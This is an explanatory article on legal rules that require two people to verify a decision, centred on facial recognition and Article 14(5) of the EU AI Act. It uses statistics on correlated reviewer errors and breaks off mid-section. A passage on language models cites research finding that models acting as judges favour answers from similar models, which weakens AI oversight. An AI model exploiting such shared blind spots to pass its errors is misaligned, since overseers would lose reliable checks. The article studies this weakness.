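# Legal rules that require two people to check a decision, and whether an AI can be one of them

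## What two-person rules are and why laws impose them

Under a two-person rule, an act takes legal effect, or may go ahead, only after two people have taken part in it or checked it. Such rules cover signing wills, releasing bank payments, making medicines and reading breast X-rays, and EU lawmakers have now written one for facial recognition systems. Software already does part of the checking in several of these fields. Whether it may replace one of the two people depends on each rule's wording and purpose.

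In 2024 Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery cooperative, tested facial recognition in 25 supermarkets. Cameras scanned everyone who came in, and software compared each face with a watchlist of people whom the store had linked to seriously harmful behaviour. If the likeness passed a threshold (90% at first, 92.5% later), the system alerted staff, and two trained staff then had to verify the match. *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, a June 2025 statement from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, lists this step among the trial's main safeguards.

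The procedure did not protect Te Ani Solomon from being wrongly told to leave a Rotorua store. *Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024) reported that on 2 April 2024 two staff told her she was banned, and kept questioning who she was after she showed them three forms of identification. Foodstuffs apologised and called the incident a "genuine case of human error". Its spokesperson said two trained staff must verify an image before anyone acts on an alert, but did not confirm whether two had done so that evening.

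During the trial the system produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. Staff approached the wrong person nine times and twice asked that person to leave, according to *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ. It is harder to establish how often they skipped the two-person check. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, quotes the regulator's inquiry report, which estimated that in up to 13 cases staff had approached someone before two of them had verified the match, or had found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. For another 104 alerts, the store's notes were unclear or incomplete. Sagen at one point treats all 117 as failures, which goes too far because a poor note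 does not prove that staff skipped the check. But a two-person rule is hard to enforce when the notes don't show whether two people checked the match.

### Persons and reviewers

A natural person is a human being. Lawyers use the phrase to distinguish humans from legal persons, such as companies, which can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in their own name. Under current law, software is neither a natural nor a legal person. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, separate AI systems from persons. They define a provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and places it on the market, as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", and an AI system as "a machine-based system".

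The difference matters in Article 14(5) of the Act, which concerns remote biometric identification. This means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The deployer (the body using the system) may not act on an identification until "at least two natural persons" have separately verified and confirmed it. Neither a company nor a program can be one of the two under that wording.

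A reviewer is any person or system whose check counts under the rule. In the Foodstuffs stores, software made the first comparison and every alert depended on it, but it was not a reviewer because the procedure required two staff members in addition to the software. A system can therefore do most of the checking without counting as either reviewer. Other rules are more open to argument because many refer only to "a second person" or "two readers", terms their drafters chose when few people expected a machine to do the job.

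### Four ways to involve a second person

In double reading, two readers assess the same medical image, usually without seeing each other's result, so the second opinion is not based on the first. Breast screening programmes are the best-known users of this method. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a panel.

In drug manufacturing, by contrast, one person performs a step and another checks it. The US rules on drug production, as they stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), required one person to add each component to a batch and a second person to verify it. This is quicker than doing the work twice. The checker also knows what the first person was supposed to do, whereas a reader in double reading usually has no expected answer to check against.

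Banks and government offices often divide a task so that no one person can start, approve and record the same transaction. Auditors call this segregation of duties. For example, one employee enters a payment, another releases it, and a third keeps the ledger. Bankers and administrators also speak of the "four-eyes principle", which requires a second person to approve what the first has prepared. Segregation of duties doesn't require the people involved to judge the same question, so the employee who keeps the ledger may have no opinion on whether the payment was wise.

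Two people may also hold an office together or sign together. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, two directors can execute a document for their company by both signing it, while a single director needs a witness. When two directors sign, each is responsible for the whole document. EU banking law requires at least two people to direct the business of a bank.

Two-person rules are much older than computing. The Wills Act 1837 makes a will in England and Wales invalid unless two witnesses are present together when the person making it signs it or acknowledges the signature. Compulsory admission to a psychiatric hospital for assessment requires recommendations from two doctors. Mental Health Law Online's *Section 2* explains that one must be an approved mental health specialist and one should, if practicable, already know the patient.

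Some procedures do not fit just one of these patterns. The two staff in a Foodstuffs store looked at the same pair of images, as two readers of a mammogram would. But they had already received an alert that the shopper was probably on the watchlist, so they were closer to the checker in a drug factory, who also starts from an answer already given.

### What the second person is for

Lawmakers have had three purposes in mind, and a single rule may serve more than one of them.

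One reason laws impose two-person rules is to catch honest mistakes. Recital 73 of the AI Act justifies the requirement of two natural persons by the "significant consequences for persons in the case of an incorrect match". A tired or hurried reviewer will sometimes accept a wrong match, and a second reviewer may notice the error.

Another reason for these rules is to prevent fraud. The 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) handbook for federal agencies, presents segregation of duties as a safeguard against "fraud, waste, and abuse". It advises managers to consider separating the authority to approve a transaction, the custody of the assets and the accounting for them. Someone who approves payments but cannot alter the accounts will find it hard to hide a theft. GAO acknowledges that two employees who collude can defeat this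 safeguard, so it reduces the risk without removing it.

The remaining purpose is to assign responsibility to someone who can answer for the decision. US drug manufacturers must record who performed, supervised or checked each significant step in making a batch. An inspector who finds a bad batch then knows whom to question, and the people who sign know in advance that they may be questioned. Automation complicates this requirement, and *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1987), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, addresses how a manufacturer should comply when the "person" on the record is a computer system.

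These purposes lead to different answers about AI. Software can catch honest mistakes, sometimes better than a colleague can. US drug law already requires less human checking when automated equipment does a step reliably. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), only one person needs to verify a component that such equipment adds to a batch. But software cannot be held responsible for a decision. Nobody can dismiss it, strike it off a professional register or question it under oath about why it approved a match, and it has no money to pay damages. The company that uses the software can be held responsible instead, but that was already true before the rule applied. Replacing one of two human reviewers with a program would therefore leave only one individual who can be held responsible, instead of two.

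Fraud prevention is an intermediate case. A payment system has no debts and can't be bribed, so in one respect it is a better second approver than a person. But anyone who can change its settings may control both halves of the transaction. GAO therefore extends segregation of duties to the technology itself and suggests having different people design, test and implement a system, so that no one person controls every critical stage.

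Much of the disagreement over AI reviewers stems from different views of what the two-person rule is for. Someone who thinks it exists to catch mistakes will want to know how accurate the software is and whether it errs on the same cases as the human reviewer. Someone who thinks it exists to assign responsibility would not accept even a program that never erred as one of the two reviewers.

Legal texts seldom state a single clear purpose for a two-person rule. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner valued the check by two staff for "ensuring that human decision making was a key part of the process", which is about who decides. In the same statement, he called for people to check that alerts are accurate, which is about catching mistakes. The AI Act also mixes purposes. Its recital gives wrong matches as the reason for the rule, but the Act requires the two natural persons to have "the necessary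 competence, training and authority". Competence and training help people judge accuracy. Authority has more to do with the power to refuse, and a person who has that power can also be held responsible for how they used it.

### Rules that require one human

Most law on automated decisions requires a human to be involved but doesn't require two. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions based on the person's explicit consent, but in both cases the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

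Human intervention of this kind may come after the decision, when the person affected asks for it, whereas a two-person rule applies beforehand, whether or not anyone complains. The shopper in Rotorua could have demanded that a manager look at the image again, but by then two employees had confronted her.

One article of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, contains both a human oversight rule and a two-person rule. Its first four paragraphs require providers to build high-risk AI systems so that natural persons can oversee them, override their output, stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. One competent overseer can satisfy all of this. The fifth paragraph requires two natural persons "in addition" for remote biometric identification. A deployer that used one attentive employee and an excellent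 second program for this purpose would have human oversight but would still break the two-person rule.

Woolworths, New Zealand's other large supermarket group, has promised something closer to the one-human model. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026), drawing on an RNZ report of 4 December, describes a trial in two stores, where the company's head of safety said a human would always be involved before staff act on an alert. One employee is enough to keep that promise, whereas Foodstuffs required two for the same kind of alert in its supermarkets.

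### Statute, guidance and contract

People use the word "rule" for texts of very different legal force. Statutes and the regulations that authorities make under them have the most force. A breach can void the act, as with a will that has only one witness, or expose the offender to a penalty. Even a binding text has no effect before its date of application. For example, Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to remote biometric identification from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed this date from August 2026.

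Guidance is a regulator's account of how to comply. The FDA's 1987 guide on computerised records is an example, while the duty to keep the records comes from a regulation. Companies usually follow guidance because it describes what an inspector will accept, but a court looks to the law itself. Non-binding text can differ from the law in ways that matter. The European Commission introduces Article 14 with a summary, marked as not legally binding, which states that "critical decisions must be verified by at least two competent individuals". The article is stricter. It covers any action or decision, not just critical ones, and requires the two people to verify the identification on which the decision rests. They must also do so separately, a requirement the summary omits.

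Some standards are binding because a statute requires organizations to follow them. GAO's *The Green Book*, the web page for its internal control handbook, explains that the Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act requires executive agencies to establish internal control in accordance with the handbook. The Act does not impose this duty on private banks. The handbook's principles are requirements for agencies, but its paragraphs on segregation of duties are only application guidance. Under that guidance, management "considers" segregation and designs other controls where it is not practical.

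Contracts and internal procedures bind only those who adopt them. A bank may promise a client that two employees will approve every large transfer, and a screening programme may write double reading into its agreement with a clinic. The Foodstuffs check was a company procedure of this sort, although the company designed its safeguards with feedback from the regulator. The check still gained some legal weight, because the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* describes the safeguards as "a key factor" in the finding that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. The inquiry limits that finding to the trial as Foodstuffs ran it, so a retailer that copied the facial recognition system but dropped the second reviewer could not rely on the finding.

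## How much a second reviewer adds, and when both make the same mistake

A second reviewer can catch the first reviewer's mistake only without making the same one. How often the second reviewer catches mistakes depends on how accurate each reviewer is and on whether the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which is harder to measure.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose one reviewer errs with probability a and the other with probability b, and their errors have correlation r. The probability that both err on the same case is then

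ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The first term is the chance that both err when their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The second term adds the overlap that comes from correlated error. (The formula is the ordinary definition of a correlation coefficient, rearranged, with each reviewer scoring 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.)

Now suppose a facial recognition system sends its reviewers a false match, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of such matches. That rate is realistic. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) puts human errors at up to 20%, even with high-quality photographs. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photos when comparing photos with people standing in front of them.

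When a and b are both 0.2, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16r. Both reviewers then confirm the false match 4% of the time if r is 0, 12% if r is 0.5, and 20% if r is 1. Once the first reviewer has accepted the wrong face, the second accepts it too in 20%, 60% or 100% of cases respectively, so a second reviewer adds nothing when r is 1.

Reviewers also reject correct matches. Suppose each does this 10% of the time. The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on how the rule treats a disagreement. Some rules let the act go ahead only if both reviewers confirm, and others treat a case as flagged if either reviewer flags it.

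| Rule and type of error | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must confirm: false match accepted | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Both must confirm: true match missed | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Either may flag: false match accepted | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Either may flag: true match missed | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |

The last column also shows how one reviewer performs alone. Under either rule, a second reviewer reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and correlation between the reviewers' errors makes both effects smaller. The Foodstuffs supermarkets required both staff to confirm a match, which protects wrongly matched shoppers but lets in more people who really are on the watchlist. A hospital that has two nurses check a dose does the opposite and lets either nurse stop it. Breast screening programmes avoid choosing between the two rules by sending disagreements to arbitration.

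### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals have had pairs of nurses check medicines for decades, on thin evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) searched for every study that measured either the effect of the practice or how faithfully nurses followed it, and found 13. It rated three as good. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from "primed" ones.

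Priming happens when the second checker learns the first checker's answer before looking. A nurse who asks a colleague to confirm "5 ml of paracetamol" has told the colleague what to expect, and people tend to see what they expect. Priming raises r in the formula.

In 2016 observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and set out the steps. The nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of them. For another 3,296, one nurse primed the other by sharing information that could influence the check. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed a double-check and 71 when they did not. Errors included every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes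 on average.

This comparison is limited because only 231 of these doses went without a full check, and nurses may have skipped it when a dose looked simple. When double-checking was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses if they did it and 37 if they didn't. Perhaps a second check helps more when people ask for it because they are unsure. The researchers had too few independent checks to tell whether independence itself helps.

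*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines in a simulation where researchers had planted errors. Each nurse worked with single checks and with independent double-checks, in random order. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%.

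A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of errors. If both members of a pair missed that many, and their misses were independent, the pair would miss 11.4% and catch 88.6%. Pairs actually caught 77.7%, which under the formula corresponds to an r of about 0.5, the middle case in the face-matching example.

Experience made a large difference, though. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, which gives an r of about 0.2, so their errors were nearly independent. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and only 67.0% in pairs. Correlation can't explain the drop, because even at r = 1 a pair should do as well as one of its members. The drop was small enough to be chance, or these nurses may have taken less care when they knew someone else would look, which psychologists call social loafing. The trial found some evidence of loafing, as their detection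 rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. In the formula, a and b are fixed, but adding a second reviewer can raise them.

A ward's paperwork would not show any of this. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of how closely nurses follow such rules, notes that a completed record of a double-check does not establish that the check was independent.

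### People who compare faces

People checking a dose can find the answer written in a chart, but reviewers of facial recognition matches have to judge for themselves whether two photographs of strangers show the same person, and most people do this badly.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested staff of the Australian Passport Office on a version of their daily work. Software compares an applicant's photograph with the passport database and returns the eight most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant under another name. The researchers put an older photograph of the applicant into half of the lists and allowed 18 seconds for each list. The 24 officers who routinely reviewed such lists were right on 48.1% of them, while 48 untrained students and members of the public were right on 47.6%.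 Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. Years of service made no difference, but individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

These scores may overstate how well the officers spot fraud at work. People are worse at spotting things they rarely see, and the researchers cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

The task is difficult partly because the software searches more than a million photographs and finds strangers who look far more like the applicant than anyone a researcher could pick out by hand. For a two-person rule, a and b should therefore be the reviewers' error rates on the software's false matches, since those are the ones they will see. Error rates on random pairs of faces would be too low. A very good lookalike is also likely to fool both reviewers, which raises r.

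White and colleagues did not test officers in pairs, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what pairing could do. If two of the routine reviewers made unrelated errors, both would be wrong on 27% of the lists, and somebody would still have to settle the cases where they disagreed. A single specialist examiner was wrong on 31%. If the two reviewers' errors were correlated at r = 0.2, both would be wrong on 32%, slightly more than the specialist. An agency might therefore gain more from choosing better reviewers than from adding a second one. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to identify faces, scored 76% on the candidate-list test, compared with 46% for students.

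Dowsett and Burton tested pairs on face matching in 2015. According to Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, people did somewhat better in pairs, but the pair was either no more accurate than its better member or less accurate than it would have been if the two members' errors were independent.

### When the machine answers first

When a machine checks first and raises an alert, as in the Foodstuffs stores, the same alert influences both reviewers before they judge the case. This is one source of the automation bias that overseers must watch for under the EU's AI Act.

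Howard and colleagues measured its effect on 343 volunteers in Maryland, who rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that they showed different people to "absolutely certain" that they showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or another human. In fact, each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

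Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 19% of the time without a label, 25% when the label read "same person", and 17% when it read "different people". It made no difference whether they believed a computer or a human had supplied the label, although more of them said they distrusted other humans. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers needed before they called two faces a match, by a full step on the scale, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". They did not measurably weaken volunteers' ability to tell faces apart.

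Everyone who reviews an alert sees the equivalent of the "same person" label. If each of two reviewers confirms 25% of false matches instead of 19%, both will confirm 6.3% of them instead of 3.6%, even if their errors are unrelated. Hiding each reviewer's decision from the other doesn't prevent this, because both still see the machine's answer.

An obvious remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the automated verdict. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used this procedure with 129 participants. Each participant judged a pair of faces unaided, then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

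Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with the system's help, but the system alone would have scored 92.3%. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell because participants abandoned correct answers. They did this on a third of the trials where their first answer had been a guess, but on only 7% of those where they had felt certain. The last two figures are rough because the system made only six errors in 78 trials. The task was also harder than a careful review, because the photographs had disappeared from the screen by the time participants answered.

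*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* explains that a person and a machine together outperform either alone only if the person corrects the machine's errors and defers to it when they would be wrong themselves. Participants in these experiments tend instead to overturn the machine's correct verdicts and let wrong ones stand, as they did in five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, described in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. The machine also influences people more when the task is harder. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that a verdict swayed people more when the faces were masked. People therefore rely on the machine most for difficult images, where it is also more likely to be wrong.

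Most of these participants were untrained and had seconds or minutes to decide. The results probably carry over to checks made in a shop, but they may not carry over to forensic work, where an examiner may spend weeks on one comparison.

### An examiner and an algorithm working apart

A person and a machine can do much better when neither sees the other's answer. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Phillips and colleagues (2018), a team from three universities and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests facial recognition software, compared trained face examiners with algorithms. Examiners were more accurate with a computer partner than with a human one, and more accurate than the best algorithms alone, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate*. GCN (2018), a government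 technology magazine, reported that merging several examiners' scores beat any individual examiner, but that merging one examiner's score with the best algorithm's was most accurate.

In this arrangement, which Howard and colleagues contrast with the usual one, the examiner decides without seeing the algorithm's result, and a third party combines the two. The method also uses scores, so the examiner's view can prevail when the examiner is nearly certain and the algorithm's score is uncertain. A two-person rule counts a hesitant yes the same as a confident one, so it loses some of the gain that Phillips and colleagues achieved.

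The algorithms in that study performed about as well as the experts. An algorithm compares quite differently with an ordinary reviewer when the photographs are good. In the same year NIST found that the best algorithms could search portraits of 12 million people with error rates below 0.2%. It added that for at least 10% of images, because of ageing or poor quality, human judgement was needed to tell matches from false positives. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for algorithms from the Japanese company NEC, at a setting where one search in 1,000 raises a false alarm.

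The tests have continued since, but much of the news about them comes from vendors. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest test. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests*, which covers the 2025 round, gives one algorithm's miss rate as "just below 0.001 percent" on photographs from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks. This may be a mistake for a proportion of 0.001, which is 0.1%. At either rate, the best software now makes far fewer errors on good images than the people who check it.

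Such a gap in error rates makes r misleading. Suppose a reviewer errs 20% of the time and a machine errs 0.2% of the time. Even if the reviewer repeats all of the machine's errors, r is only 0.09, because the reviewer also makes many errors that the machine does not. Someone who read 0.09 as "almost independent" would conclude that the reviewer is a good safeguard, when the reviewer catches none of the machine's errors. For a pair like this, the useful figure is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches.

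That share still matters, because even a small error rate produces real cases when many people are scanned. At one false alarm per 1,000 searches, a retailer that scans 10,000 shoppers a day would get ten false alerts a day. A single reviewer who wrongly confirms 20% of them would let through two a day, and two reviewers with an r of 0.5 would let through an average of 1.2.

Shop and street cameras also take worse pictures than passport offices. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people match low-resolution faces, starts from the known fact that algorithms lose accuracy when there are few pixels between the eyes. The human reviewer works from the same blurred image. Howard and colleagues suspect that people and algorithms rely on similar features of a face. If so, people will find some of the machine's errors hard to see.

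A second reviewer who looks at different evidence can avoid repeating the first reviewer's mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches, as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A second reviewer who looked at the same two photographs might well have confirmed the match, but one who compared the footage with Woodruff in person would have had a good chance of stopping the arrest.

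### Two reviewers built on one model

Using two programs avoids some of these problems, because software does not loaf and cannot defer to the other reviewer's answer unless someone gives it that answer. But the two programs may share training data, methods or an entire underlying model. In 2025, two research groups measured how much language models' errors overlap.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would produce agreement 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

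This figure is different from r, which depends on how often both reviewers are wrong, whether or not they give the same answer. Agreement on the same wrong answer is more dangerous, because two different wrong answers at least show that something is wrong. A yes-or-no question such as "is this the same person?" has only one wrong answer, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree.

When both were wrong, two models from Meta's Llama family chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one was built on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer who picked those two for variety would have gained almost nothing.

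In Kim and colleagues' regression on the 71-model leaderboard, accuracy mattered more for agreement between two models than whether they came from the same developer. The predicted agreement is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer adds only two percentage points.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with human labellers' ratings. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65 on average. This probably overstates the shared error, because when a human rating was wrong, all the models would seem to err in the same direction.

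Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to r. They started from "error consistency", which is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share that chance would produce at their levels of accuracy. When both models have the same error rate, k is exactly equal to r. The group refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of how confident each model was. They too found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

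They then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge here acts as a second reviewer, and if it shares the first model's misconception, it will pass the error as correct.

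More capable models may still make a better pair, even with a higher r. Two models that each err 20% of the time, with an r of 0.3, are both wrong in 8.8% of cases. If each errs 5% of the time and r is 0.7, both are wrong in 3.6%. However, the second model adds less in the more capable pair, where it cuts the error rate by little more than a quarter, compared with more than half in the weaker pair.

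Two reviewers built on one model are the extreme case. If both receive the same input, the second largely repeats the first, apart from randomness in how the model generates answers. Giving them different instructions may not help much. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a model's prompts and randomness settings did not make the computer code it wrote more varied. Both 2025 papers used mainly exam questions, so they don't show how often two face-matching systems or two readers of X-rays would make the same mistakes.

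An organisation can measure how often two reviewers make the same mistake if it has cases with known answers. Suppose that two systems each wrongly accept 50 of 1,000 known false matches. If their errors were unrelated, they would both accept about two or three of the same false matches. If they both accept the same 30, the correlation between their errors, r, is nearly 0.6, even if the systems are different brands. The same test is worth running on human reviewers who use AI, because two employees who each give the image to the same model and accept its answer will both repeat that model's errors, even though they satisfy a rule that requires two people.

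## The EU rule on biometric identification: what two people must do before anyone acts

EU lawmakers wrote Article 14(5) of the AI Act for AI systems, so it is clearer than older two-person rules about whether software can be a reviewer, though less clear about what the two people must do. In the European Commission's online copy, the deployer may take "no action or decision" based on a biometric identification until two natural persons with the right competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

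The rule protects only against false matches. When the software finds no match, there is no identification to verify, so nobody has to look for people it missed. One employee can also dismiss an alert alone, because two people have to confirm a match only before someone acts on it.

### Which systems the rule covers

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification systems, which appear in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat each part of the definition as a separate condition: the purpose of identifying people, the lack of active involvement, and the comparison with a reference database. Software that tracks someone through a station by their red scarf is not covered, because a scarf is not biometric data. A phone that unlocks for its owner is not covered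 either, because it only confirms that a person is who they claim to be.

Active involvement is the hardest condition to apply. In the Commission's view, people must do something to be actively involved, such as consciously presenting themselves to a sensor, and telling them about the cameras is not enough. The table gives some of the draft's examples, several of which also appear in *Biometrics*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help site.

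| Use | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras on the walls or ceilings of metro stations | Yes | Passengers take no active part |
| Search of a broadcaster's archive for public figures | Yes | The people filmed take no active part |
| Camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans | No | Fans step in front of it to get in |
| Scanner at a fenced public event that looks for terrorism suspects | No | Visitors know about the check and stand in a marked zone facing the sensor |
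| Border gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport chip | No | It only confirms that the passport belongs to the traveller |
| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Yes | It does more than confirm a claimed identity |

Some of these results fit badly with the purpose of the two-person rule, which is to prevent harm from incorrect matches. A visitor wrongly matched to a list of terrorism suspects faces that harm whether or not she stood in a marked zone. The European Commission's *Recital 17*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the definition, justifies excluding identity verification by its "minor impact on fundamental rights". That phrase fairly describes unlocking a phone, but not searching a terrorism watchlist.

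The border gate and the event scanner are also hard to reconcile, because the traveller and the visitor both face a camera on purpose. One possible explanation, which the draft does not give, is that the visitor knows about the watchlist, while the traveller may think the gate only checks the passport.

A supermarket that scans everyone who walks in, as Foodstuffs did in New Zealand, would probably need two reviewers in the EU, because its customers walk past the cameras rather than presenting themselves to a sensor. But a retailer could cite the stadium example, and it would have a good argument that the rule did not apply if it made customers stop at a gate and look into a camera. These conclusions are inferences, because the Commission gives no example of a shop that checks customers against a watchlist.

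A short watchlist does not exempt a system from the rule. According to the Commission's draft, a reference database may contain the data of a single person. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide to human oversight from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, could mislead a retailer on this point. It distinguishes "identification", a search of a whole population, from "recognition", a search of a limited group chosen in advance, and adds that the Act concerns identification. A shop's watchlist is such a limited group. But the Act's definition of biometric identification sets no minimum database size, so the Commission's reading is safer.

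A supplier might also try to avoid the rule through Article 6(3), which exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk of harm. *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the high-risk rules, includes among the exempt cases a system that performs only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The supplier could argue that an alert merely prepares the human check. A court would be unlikely to accept this argument, because every system that Article 14(5) covers hands its results to people, so all of them would be exempt. Suppliers do decide initially whether their own systems are exempt, but they must document that assessment and register the system, and authorities can penalise those that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

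### One match, from alert to action

Suppose a supermarket in Spain uses a covered system in 2028. A camera films a shopper as she enters, and the software finds that her face resembles a photograph on the watchlist closely enough to alert a guard. The shop is not yet allowed to act on this identification, so it cannot tell her to leave or warn its other branches that she is in town.

The guard compares the two images and records that they show the same person. A second employee then makes the same comparison and confirms the match. Someone may approach the shopper only after the system has logged who both employees were. The Act sets no minimum time for these steps, so two attentive people could finish before she reaches the checkout.

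The phrase "no action or decision" has no threshold of seriousness, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Taken literally, the AI Act's wording would require two people to check each match before a broadcaster labelled a politician in its archive footage. It might also forbid the guard to follow the shopper around the store while a colleague checks the match. The wording must at least allow whatever people need to do to verify the match, or nobody could comply, but the Act does not say where verification ends and action begins. Asking the shopper for identification could be either, so it is safer to check the images first.

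The shop may still act on other grounds. If the guard sees her put a bottle in her coat, he can stop her for that, because he is not relying on the identification.

If one reviewer confirms the match and the other rejects it or cannot tell, the shop may not act, because Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm the match. The article has no equivalent of the arbitration step in breast screening.

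The article does not clearly forbid a tie-breaker either. It requires "at least two" people to confirm, so a shop could send disagreements to a third employee and argue that two out of three is enough. The literal wording supports this, but the safeguard would be weaker. In the earlier example, reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and reject 10% of true ones. If their errors are unrelated, adding a third reviewer to settle disagreements raises the share of false matches accepted from 4% to 10.4% and cuts the share of true matches rejected from 19% to 2.8%. A shop that kept asking employees until two said yes would accept even more false matches, and a court could reasonably hold that it had not verified the match at all.

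### What "separately" adds

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not include the word "separately". It already required two natural persons to verify and confirm an identification, and required the system to log who they were. It did not require them to have any particular competence, and it did not exempt the police. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons, did not explain the rule. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the proposal's "human-centric approach" to earlier Commission strategy papers.

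The Council, which represents member state governments, added the word "separately" in the version it adopted on 6 December 2022. It also added the exemption for police and border authorities and most of the explanation now in recital 73. The European Parliament's version of 14 June 2023 had none of these, but it required the two people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to europeansources.info, and the final text combines both sets of changes.

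Recital 73, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, answers three practical questions about the two reviewers:

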